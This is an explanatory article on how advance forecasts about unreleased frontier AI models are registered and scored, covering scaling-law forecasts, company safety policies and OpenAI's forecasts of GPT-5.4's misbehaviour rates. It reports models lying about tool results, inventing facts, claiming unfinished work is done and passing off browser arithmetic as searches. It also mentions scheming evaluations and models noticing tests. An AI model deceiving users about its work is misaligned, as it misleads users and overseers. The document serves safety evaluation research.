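# Recording and scoring advance predictions about unreleased frontier AI models

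## The steps from forecast to score for an unreleased model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Before a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases one, people inside and outside the company have opinions about what it will be able to do and how it will behave. An advance prediction turns such an opinion into a claim that a later measurement can show to be wrong, and it is fixed before its author has seen that measurement. Advance predictions test how well people understand a model. Explaining a model's behaviour after the fact is easy, and the explanation may be worthless. A prediction that comes closer to the result than a crude guess is some evidence that its author knows how the model works.

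### How a frontier model reaches the public

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from a very large collection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants. Anthropic copies the model at various points and evaluates several of these copies, which it calls snapshots, so it has a series of scores well before the product is finished.

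Employees use the model next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests (which check whether the model acts as its developers intend) that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use and then wider access for staff who wanted Astra as a coding agent. OpenAI says staff had the model for weeks before launch. Outside testers also evaluate models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Opus 5 for hacking skills and misaligned behaviour, although Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

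Models are often released late and in stages, so a forecast that depends on the word "release" needs to specify whose access counts. Google gave cyber defenders the first access to Gemini 4 Carbon, with wider availability to follow, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). OpenAI slowed the release of Astra to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

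People run evaluations at each of these stages. An evaluation is a test with set tasks, a procedure and a way of marking the answers. Developers gather the results in a system card, the report on testing and safety that they publish with a model. The Opus 5 system card is more than 190 pages long and covers help with chemical and biological weapons, hacking, harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in web pages, honesty and overconfidence, and a long series of benchmarks (standard tests that many developers report) in coding, mathematics, law and medicine. Outsiders often first learn the outcome from the system card.

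A score measures a model together with its harness, meaning the software and settings used to run it (the tools, prompts, memory and budget). Safeguards also vary between tests. Anthropic tested the final snapshot of Opus 5 with its safeguards in place, except where noted in the card. OpenAI tested how Astra handles harmful requests without the product's system-level safeguards. Someone who predicts "the refusal rate" without specifying whether safeguards are in place has two chances to be right, because the prediction could be scored against either setup.

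### The seven steps

Suppose a forecaster thinks a company's next model will score about 60 percent on a difficult coding test. Turning that prediction into a result a sceptic would accept takes seven steps.

| Step | What happens | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The predictor names the model, the evaluation, the harness and the date, and gives a probability or a range. | A vague statement fits almost any result. |
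| Fix | The predictor deposits the text, or a digital fingerprint of it, under a date that others can check. | The predictor can write or alter the prediction once the result is out. |
| Hold | Somebody keeps the record, in secret if necessary, until the result is in. | The prediction disappears, or it leaks and influences the people who run the test. |
| Open | The holder reveals every sealed prediction at a time agreed beforehand. | The predictor reveals the hits and buries the misses. |
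| Resolve | Somebody decides, under criteria written in advance, what the outcome was. | The parties argue over which of several published scores counts. |
| Score | A rule chosen in advance turns the prediction and the outcome into a number. | The predictor picks whichever measure flatters the forecast. |
| Publish | The predictor or the holder reports all the predictions, their scores and any change of plan. | Readers see a selection, and nobody learns from the failures. |

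Registering a prediction means depositing it, together with the scoring plan, in a dated record that the predictor cannot secretly change. Researchers sometimes have good reason to revise a plan, so they may still change it openly. A record that keeps both versions lets readers judge the revision.

Published scores can change, so whether a forecast is right can depend on when it is resolved. Astra's system card came out on September 3, and on September 22 OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier run.

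Scoring also needs a baseline, a simple forecast that the prediction has to beat to show skill. An obvious choice is "no change from the last model". Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this baseline in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* when they forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave. Without a baseline, a forecaster who correctly predicts that a new model will refuse 97 percent of harmful requests can seem skilled even if the old model also refused 97 percent.

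Publishing the results includes reporting the predictions that failed, which forecasters may be tempted to leave out. Rhodes and Singer (2026) reported one in *BMMS*, a paper on testing models against written rulebooks. They had predicted that 60 to 90 percent of the obligations they took from one article of the EU's AI Act would pass their screen for rules that an AI assistant could itself keep or break. They measured 39.3 percent and published both figures.

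### Four moments at which to predict

A prediction about a new model can be made before training, during training, between training and release, or after release but before the predictor has looked at the outcome data. The predictor has more information at each later stage.

Before training, there is no model to examine. The forecaster works from the planned compute, data quantity and model size, and from the record of earlier models. The forecaster also has to guess at post-training decisions that nobody has made yet. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a research field for anticipating how AI systems will perform, gives the example of a company that wants to estimate a hypothetical model's accuracy before paying for an extremely expensive training run. It cites OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as a case of this.

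During training, the developer can test snapshots of the model and forecast the final score largely by extending the curve of partial results. Once training ends, the developer can run the benchmark on the finished model. An insider who "predicts" a score at that stage may already know the result, so an honest registration lists the evaluations that the predictor has seen. Some things remain unknown even then, above all what a very large number of users will do with the model.

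After a model's release, the predictor may have learned something about its behavior by using it, reading complaints about it or talking to colleagues who monitor its traffic. The prediction is still outcome-blinded if the predictor has not seen the outcome data, but readers largely have to take this on trust. Williams and colleagues registered one version of their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release in March 2026 and a revised version in April, the day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes.

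Why should a later success impress less? The strength of a correct prediction, as evidence that its author understands the model, depends on a ratio:

P(correct, if the author understands the model) / P(correct, if the author does not)

Suppose that before training, an expert comes within five points of the final score 60 percent of the time, while someone who merely repeats the previous model's score does so 20 percent of the time. The expert is three times as likely to succeed, so a success is evidence of expertise. In the last week of training, the expert might succeed 95 percent of the time, and someone who copies the latest snapshot's score 90 percent. The ratio is now about 1.06, so a success is very little evidence of expertise, even though the expert's forecasts have become more accurate.

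The ratio depends on what the predictor knew, so the date of a prediction is only a rough guide to it. An outsider who forecasts from press reports the day before launch may have less information than an engineer had before training began. Late predictions are still useful, because a developer deciding whether to release a model wants the most accurate forecast available, whether or not it is impressive.

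### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Predictions of capability concern what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems, so "Astra will solve at least 90 percent of FrontierMath Tier 4" would have been a prediction of capability. It would have been correct by OpenAI's own figure of 98 percent, given in the announcement *GPT-6 Astra*.

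Predictions of behaviour are about what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. "GPT-5.4 will do this in fewer than 10 of every 100,000 replies" is a prediction of behaviour because it is about how often the model will do something it is clearly able to do.

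Forecasts of capability and forecasts of behaviour go wrong in different ways. When a model passes a capability test, the result sets what *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much in that setting. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have passed with a better harness. A forecast of a capability score is therefore also a forecast of how hard the testers will try. A forecast of how often a model will behave in some way depends on which situations are counted. OpenAI built some of Astra's safety tests from cases that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A forecaster who confused the error rate on these tests with the rate in average traffic would be badly wrong about the number, even if they had judged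 the model correctly.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the contrast a mathematical form. A standard model from the theory of testing puts the chance of success on a task at σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance changes around that difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a tendency, they multiply two such curves,

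σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only while it lies between the limits b₁ and b₂. Their illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The offers are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so a model can fail through timidity as well as through recklessness.

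The experiments pushed six families of models towards one tendency or its opposite. Ability and tendency together predicted the results better than either did alone. This supports forecasting both, but the tests used easy multiple-choice questions designed to bring out the tendencies, and those conditions differ from public use of a frontier model.

### Chan's proposal to test the predictors

In an April 2024 post for the research organisation GovAI, *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan proposed using predictions to test the people who evaluate models. He notes that a model is used in far more varied conditions in public than in any laboratory. Users got round GPT-4's safeguards shortly after its release, despite earlier testing. Since nobody can test every condition, those who decide whether to release a model need to know how far its test results apply to untested situations.

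Chan proposes to measure this directly by having an administrator run a first set of evaluations and give the results to a predictor, who then forecasts the results of a second set without running it. He reasons that someone who cannot forecast the second set probably cannot forecast the model's behaviour in the real world either.

He mostly has the developer in mind as the predictor, particularly its evaluation team, which could run the exercise privately to decide how much to trust its own tests. He also mentions regulators who test themselves and companies that use models on a large scale. In his worked example, a developer needs a regulator's approval. The regulator builds new tests in the same task category as those the developer submitted. It puts the developer in a monitored setting with no means of running the tests and describes them in detail. The developer predicts, yes or no,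 whether the model will succeed on each test, and the regulator compares the predictions with what the model does. If little more than 50 percent are correct, the regulator might ask for more evaluations, demand closer monitoring after release, or block release until the predictions improve.

Fifty percent accuracy is a low bar. If the model succeeds at nine tasks in ten, a developer can score 90 percent by answering yes every time, without understanding the model. Chan's appendix describes a better standard, which is to compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. A developer with any real understanding of the model should beat that group.

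Chan concedes that the exercise may not be worthwhile. A developer in doubt about its tests could run more of them and skip the predictions, and if wide testing found nothing dangerous, perhaps it could trust the model even though some results were surprising. More testing is the better choice when a feasible set of tests can cover most of the model's eventual use. But if users will attach new tools after release and give the model tasks that nobody anticipated, somebody has to extrapolate beyond the tests, and it would be good to know whether that person has a record of doing it well.

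Chan also worries that accuracy may hardly differ between developers, possibly because nobody can predict these results. Scoring developers individually would then be wasted effort. The restrictions on the predictor are hard to set, because loose ones let a developer secretly run the tests and report the answers, while very strict ones make even a well-understood model unpredictable. Underestimating a dangerous capability can do more harm than overestimating it, but a regulator that punishes underestimates more heavily gives developers a reason to overestimate everything. Chan suggests grading the written reasoning along with the answer, or looking for a pattern of overestimates across several rounds.

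There is a little evidence on whether one set of evaluations predicts another. In May 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, designed evaluations of what it considered necessary components of scheming, which is roughly a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. In December it published evaluations of scheming itself. It later found that results on the components had limited power to predict results on scheming. Apollo describes this analysis as less rigorous than its published papers, and the analysis used old results, whereas Chan would have forecasts made beforehand. Still, the same specialists produced both sets of tests, seven months apart, so predicting one from the other should have been easier than predicting how a model behaves when the public uses it.

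## Developers' forecasts of capability before and during training

Before training a large model, a developer can train much smaller models by the same method and measure how their results change with computing power, or compute. If the results lie on a smooth curve, the developer can extend the curve to the planned model. Developers do this partly for safety, but also because a large model is harder to adjust and retrain than a small one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) called extensive tuning infeasible for a run as large as GPT-4's, so the company wanted training methods that behaved predictably from small scale to large.

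### Extending a curve

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a model that predicts the text better has a lower loss. OpenAI's stated reason for forecasting loss is that averaging over every token in the test text keeps random noise low.

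As a developer spends more compute on training, the loss tends to fall along a curve of this form:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the compute, a is positive and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. To fit the law, the developer chooses the values of a, b and c that bring the curve closest to the losses of the small models.

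Take an invented example, in which a developer has trained three small models and wants to forecast a fourth, much larger one.

| Compute, as a share of the large run | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1/100,000,000 | 2.60 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1.80 |
| 1/10,000 | 1.40 |
| 1 (the large run) | forecast: 1.10 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.80 and the second by 0.40. Under the law, each further hundredfold increase lowers it by half as much as the last. The large run is two such increases away, so the loss should fall by another 0.20 and then 0.10, to 1.10. All later increases together would lower it by only 0.10 more, so c is 1.00. The fitted law is L(C) = 0.1C^(−0.15) + 1, where C is measured in units of the large run's compute.

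Small measurement errors grow when the curve is extrapolated to a larger model. If the third model's loss had been 1.42 instead of 1.40, the same method would have given a forecast of about 1.15, so an error of 0.02 in one measurement becomes 0.05 in the forecast. The form of the curve matters even more. A developer who left out c and drew a plain power law through the last two points would forecast about 0.85, which is below the full law's floor of 1.00.

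With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens, since e^1.10 is roughly 3. Researchers call this number the perplexity. It measures how well the model predicts text in general, so predicting whether the model can write working software requires a further forecast.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of its compute, without using partial results from the run. The loss was measured on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI describes the forecast as highly accurate and shows the match in a graph, but does not state the error as a number.

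It also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python programs. This was harder, because a model's success on a single problem sometimes falls as models get larger. OpenAI found that the results became more regular when it averaged over many problems in a particular way:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. E_P is the average over a set P of problems, and α and k are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the pass rates approach 100 percent. OpenAI fitted this law to models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute.

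Averaging the logarithms of pass rates gives a different result from an ordinary average because it penalises very low pass rates heavily. If a model passes one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, its ordinary average is 50 percent, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30 percent. The formula does not directly forecast GPT-4's ordinary HumanEval score, which was 67.0 percent, compared with 48.1 percent for GPT-3.5.

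The method also works only on problems that even the small models solve occasionally, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. OpenAI restricted the analysis to problems that every model solved at least once, given a large number of attempts, and left the 15 hardest problems out of its forecasts. This is a serious limitation for safety, because developers most need forecasts for dangerous tasks that small models never manage, and those tasks provide no usable pass rates to extrapolate from.

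OpenAI divided the remaining problems into six buckets by difficulty, based on how the smaller models had done. It published a graph for the third-easiest bucket, where the forecast was very accurate. It says the forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, the main exception being the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

OpenAI gives neither the size of this miss nor a reason for it. The scale may have exaggerated it. If the forecast was a 99 percent pass rate and the result was 97 percent, a programmer would hardly notice the difference, but −log(pass rate) would be about three times as large as forecast. GPT-4 may instead have become noticeably worse at some easy problems, and readers can't tell which explanation is right without the numbers.

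The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One of them, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time rather than by how it turned out. GPT-4 reversed the downward trend, whereas a forecaster who extended the earlier results would have predicted a further decline. OpenAI cites the reversal as evidence that certain capabilities remain hard to predict.

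### What readers had to take on trust

OpenAI first disclosed these forecasts in the report that gave the results. It says that it "registered" the HumanEval forecasts before training was complete, using only information available before training began. Its account of the forecasts doesn't name a registry, give a date or reproduce the registered text. Readers therefore can't confirm when OpenAI made the forecasts, whether it made others that failed and went unreported, or whether it chose the six buckets and excluded the hardest problems in advance. It could have made both choices before seeing GPT-4's results, since they depended on the smaller models' results.

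In the report, OpenAI also withholds GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method. The graphs set GPT-4's compute to 1 and show the smaller models' compute as fractions of it. A reader could refit the curves to the plotted points, but could not check whether OpenAI had trained other small models that fitted less well. The loss forecast is even harder to check because OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that nobody outside the company has.

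None of this suggests that OpenAI invented the forecasts. It disclosed its miss on the easiest bucket, which it could have left out to look better. But an outsider would struggle to distinguish an honest account of every forecast from a selection of the best ones. If OpenAI had published a cryptographic hash of the forecasts while GPT-4 was still training, it could later have proved when they were made without revealing anything about the model at the time.

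### After the 2023 plan

OpenAI planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and it hoped that this would become a common goal in the field. The forecasts it later registered for GPT-5.4 concerned how often a finished model would misbehave, so they don't carry out the plan to predict capabilities before training.

OpenAI publicly warned about Astra's capabilities before releasing the model. It said that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met this threshold. The earlier warning was useful and turned out to be right, but it cannot be scored because "might" is compatible with either outcome. A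 probability of 30 or 80 percent would have told the public more and left a record of how well OpenAI judged the model. It would still have been a late forecast, since OpenAI already had a version of Astra to examine.

More recently, the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна reported in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* that OpenAI has published data on how the perplexity of its models changes. OpenAI treats perplexity as the closest thing to an IQ score for a model and proposes that developers prove their safeguards adequate before crossing successive capability thresholds. Perplexity is another form of loss, which OpenAI forecast for GPT-4 over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. If the industry defined thresholds by perplexity, a developer could probably estimate before training whether a planned model would cross one. Because the published data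 cover existing models, they would help outsiders make their own forecasts but would not replace a developer's forecast of its next model.

Forecasts based only on pretraining compute capture less of a model's ability than they did in 2023, because they miss gains from advances in reasoning. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining and that post-training made little difference to them. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and that it was therefore releasing better models more often.

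One alternative is to forecast from data on finished models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares six such methods on 38 models. Some predict a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Others first estimate a model's general ability, then predict the score from that estimate. The best method used the release date to estimate a summary of the model's results on many benchmarks. A close second used the date to estimate the model's Elo rating, which comes from users' choices between pairs of answers. The comparison was a back-test, in which the researchers already had the results they were "forecasting", so it is weaker evidence than successful sealed forecasts would be.

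The same researchers also forecast future scores. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in existing software, they predicted a success rate of 55 percent by early 2026 if testers made little effort to draw out the models' abilities, and 85 percent if they made a great effort. The 30-point gap comes from the testers' effort and the harness, so a developer forecasting its own model's score would have to specify both.

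### Forecasts in company safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that links stronger precautions to thresholds of dangerous capability. They test models at intervals, and models can improve between tests. A company that finds a model safely below a threshold is therefore also forecasting that nothing will cross it before the next test.

*Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the hidden assumptions in AI evaluations, describes what a capability forecast depends on. Evaluators often test for precursor capabilities, which are simpler skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. They have to assume that a model needs the precursors to develop the dangerous capability, and that enough compute separates the precursors from that capability for a test to catch them first. If a third factor produces both, they may appear together and the test will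 give no warning. Evaluators also have to keep track of everything that will change between present and future models, and their forecasts must be accurate enough to rely on.

Anthropic originally required a safety margin, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, between the models it tested and the danger threshold. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish this margin and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques. It relied on observation and rough predictions, and removed the fixed margin in October 2024. The company considered the risk small for the time being but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

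Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) instead set a looser requirement, that the company make "informal forecasts" as part of each comprehensive assessment of a model. Anthropic had to estimate how far widely available techniques for getting more out of a model might improve, and how the model would do on the same tests when the next round began. A new assessment was due when a model had improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in compute, or when six months of improvements in post-training and related techniques had accumulated. Anthropic used elapsed time for the second condition because it had no measure of how much those techniques added.

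The clause set no format for the forecasts and named nobody to score them, though Anthropic said it aimed to improve them until it could rely on them to judge risk. The company would probably have needed to score the forecasts to know when they were good enough. Anthropic also says it drew on expert forecasters, among other sources, when it chose which capabilities to prioritise, but it doesn't name them or give their forecasts there.

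Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, no longer contains the forecasting clause. It commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, its safeguards and its plans for monitoring. Anthropic also promises to publicly grade its progress on safety projects, but not its forecasts of what its models will be able to do.

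One of the thresholds still depends on a forecast. Anthropic will treat AI research as dramatically accelerated if progress runs at double the usual rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. Progress must be double both the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI and "the rate we'd expect", which somebody has to estimate. Suppose Anthropic expects compute and better methods together to produce a ninefold gain in a year. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. If nobody writes the expected rate down beforehand, the company could raise its expectations in good faith as progress speeds up, and never find that it has crossed the threshold. Registering the expected rate each year would remove this danger with little effort.

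OpenAI's comparable threshold uses a past baseline, which OpenAI can't change later. Its *Preparedness Framework* counts self-improvement as Critical if, among other possibilities, AI brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months. People may still disagree about what counts as a generation.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described processes including forecasting, tracking, evaluation and protection. The 2025 version opens by describing OpenAI's approach as tracking and preparing for dangerous capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Critical capabilities call for safeguards during development, so OpenAI has good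 reason to anticipate these capabilities before it has a finished model to test.

These arrangements may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for hacking. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. More frequent reviews shorten the period each forecast has to cover, which is one way to cope with poor forecasts.

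Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, comes closest to building a forecast into the test. DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" for each dangerous level of capability, to flag that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. It fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, apart from some low-risk releases to small groups, and considers another full assessment if a later version is materially more capable. When a model sets off an alert, DeepMind examines how close the model is to the dangerous level, with help from internal and external experts as needed. If the level is still distant and the risk is acceptable, DeepMind may move the alert threshold.

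An evaluator could score these alerts fairly easily by counting how often a model reached a dangerous level with no earlier alert and how often an alert came far too early. DeepMind's description of its risk assessment includes no such count. Moving a threshold after a false alarm is reasonable, but unless the company keeps a public record of the old value, outsiders can't tell whether its alerts are improving. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds the update an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

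## OpenAI's registered forecast of misbehaviour rates in GPT-5.4

In March 2026 a team at OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of GPT-5.4 that reasons before it answers, would misbehave in ChatGPT. The team registered its forecasts, scored them against real conversations and published the results, including the unfavourable ones. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

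### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Since tests built from difficult prompts don't show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, Williams and colleagues reuse real conversations instead, a method they call deployment simulation:

1. They draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. They remove the current model's reply and have the unreleased model write a new one.
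3. They search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that they aren't yet tracking, and add any they find to their list.
4. A grader (here GPT-5 Thinking, with fixed instructions) checks the new replies for each misbehaviour on the list. The share that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

If the unreleased model writes 200,000 replies and the grader flags 40 of them as harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000 replies.

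Simulating conversations avoids the need to write a prompt for each possible failure. It also makes the model less likely to notice that it is being tested, which matters because noticing could change how it behaves. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests, it labelled 5.4 percent of the real ones and 5.1 percent of the simulated ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, the figure was between 98.9 and 100 percent.

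The method assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. It also replaces only one reply per conversation, so it can miss how a user and a model react to each other over time, although simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. The method cannot forecast very rare failures, and OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages.

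Tools are the hardest part to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm that the team wants to forecast. The registered forecasts covered only ChatGPT, but in a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time at first, and 49.5 percent of the time, close to chance, once the second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

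### The categories and the measure of error

The team made forecasts for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, hate, extremism, sexual content, help with violent crime, and replies that encourage emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concern deception, such as inventing facts, lying about what a tool returned, claiming that unfinished work is done, and calculator hacking (passing off sums done in the browser as a search).

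Most of these behaviours are rare, so the team usually measures error as a ratio. For a forecast rate r₁ and an observed rate r₂, the symmetric multiplicative error is

max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁).

A forecast of 10 per 100,000 has an error of 2× if the observed rate is either 20 or 5. A perfect forecast scores 1×. A rate of zero would make the ratio infinite, so the team adds half a case to every count and one to the number of replies. Zero cases in 200,000 replies then becomes a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

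The measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although underestimates are usually more dangerous when a company is deciding whether to release a model. It also ignores scale, so forecasting 1 when the outcome is 3 counts as the same size of error as forecasting 100 when the outcome is 300.

### Registration, amendment and correction

The team registered its forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rule on the Open Science Framework, a public website where researchers deposit dated study plans. Williams and colleagues date this first registration to March 6 and say it came before the release. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated March 5, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, gives March 5 as the release date. The team's sampling dates also fit a March 5 release, because it planned to measure outcomes from day 7 to day 21 after release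 and sampled conversations from March 12 to March 26.

Time zones may explain the discrepancy. San Francisco was eight hours behind Universal Time, so a registration filed there after 4 p.m. on March 5 would be dated March 6 if the site used Universal Time. For the registration to have come first, though, GPT-5.4 would have had to come out later that day. The team may instead have counted the release from a later stage of the rollout, or made a mistake. The dates don't support the claim that the forecast was registered before release, but this makes little difference to the test, because the registration still came six days before the measurement window opened.

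After GPT-5.4's release, the team made its simulation more realistic and registered amended forecasts on April 20. It kept the same categories, window, hypotheses, scoring rule and statistical tests. The team says none of its members looked at the outcomes until April 21. By April 20, people had been using GPT-5.4 for more than six weeks, and the measurement window had been closed for 25 days. If the team's account is right, it made the amended forecasts without looking at the outcomes, but they are not advance forecasts of an unreleased model.

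After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two errors in its comparisons. A programming error had made the forecasts based on OpenAI's older test prompts look worse than they were. The team had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both errors had made the simulation look better by comparison.

### Results against two baselines

The registration included two baselines. The first, "no change", used GPT-5.2's observed rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4. The second used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For each category, the team fitted a line relating the earlier models' failure rates on these prompts to their rates in real use (both on a logarithmic scale), then used GPT-5.4's result on the prompts to estimate its real rate. This baseline exists for only nine of the 20 categories.

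The team compared the methods using a likelihood score, which is higher when a forecast assigned more probability to the observed counts. They averaged the difference in scores over the categories.

| Stage | Simulation better than "no change" | p | Simulation better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, March 6 | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories | 0.13 |
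| Amended forecasts, April 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis, after the outcomes were known | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from reversing the signs of the differences between two methods. If neither method is better, each difference was equally likely to have either sign. Nine categories give 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of these favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real result does, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

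With the copying error corrected, the forecasts did not beat the "no change" baseline at any stage. The error had given the amended forecasts a slightly better average score than the baseline, but with the correct rate for invented facts, their score was slightly worse.

The p-value for the comparison with Challenging Prompts is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say readers should not treat the result as confirmatory, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The correction made their own method look worse, so they probably didn't make it to get a favourable result. The first forecasts, the only ones made at about the time of release, did not pass this test.

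Challenging Prompts is also a weak baseline, because the team had only three earlier models to fit each line to. For help with non-violent crime, the line gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4. Based on the published scores for the nine categories, a forecast of "no change" would have outperformed Challenging Prompts by a margin about 95 percent as large as the simulation's.

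A third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more. The team's audit of real conversations found none. This result depends on the audit catching every new behaviour that appears at least ten times in roughly 700,000 conversations. There is little evidence that it does. The automated audit found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, but the team already knew about that behaviour, and it was fairly common.

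### Where the forecasts went right and wrong

The averages conceal some large successes and failures. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies, using the amended forecasts and the corrected baseline.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
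| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The simulation can predict a rise in misbehaviour, which a forecast of "no change" cannot do, however good its average score. For example, the rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly.

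The forecast's worst error was on calculator hacking. The simulation predicted that it would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. A developer who relied on the forecast would have been reassured about a form of deception that was getting worse.

To find the cause of the errors, the team ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the results with its behaviour in real use. Because the model and conversations were the same, any gap had to come from the simulated environment. That gap accounted for most of the largest errors. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software it used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. It estimates that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. This is encouraging, but the team made the diagnosis after the fact, and testing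 the fix will require a later forecast.

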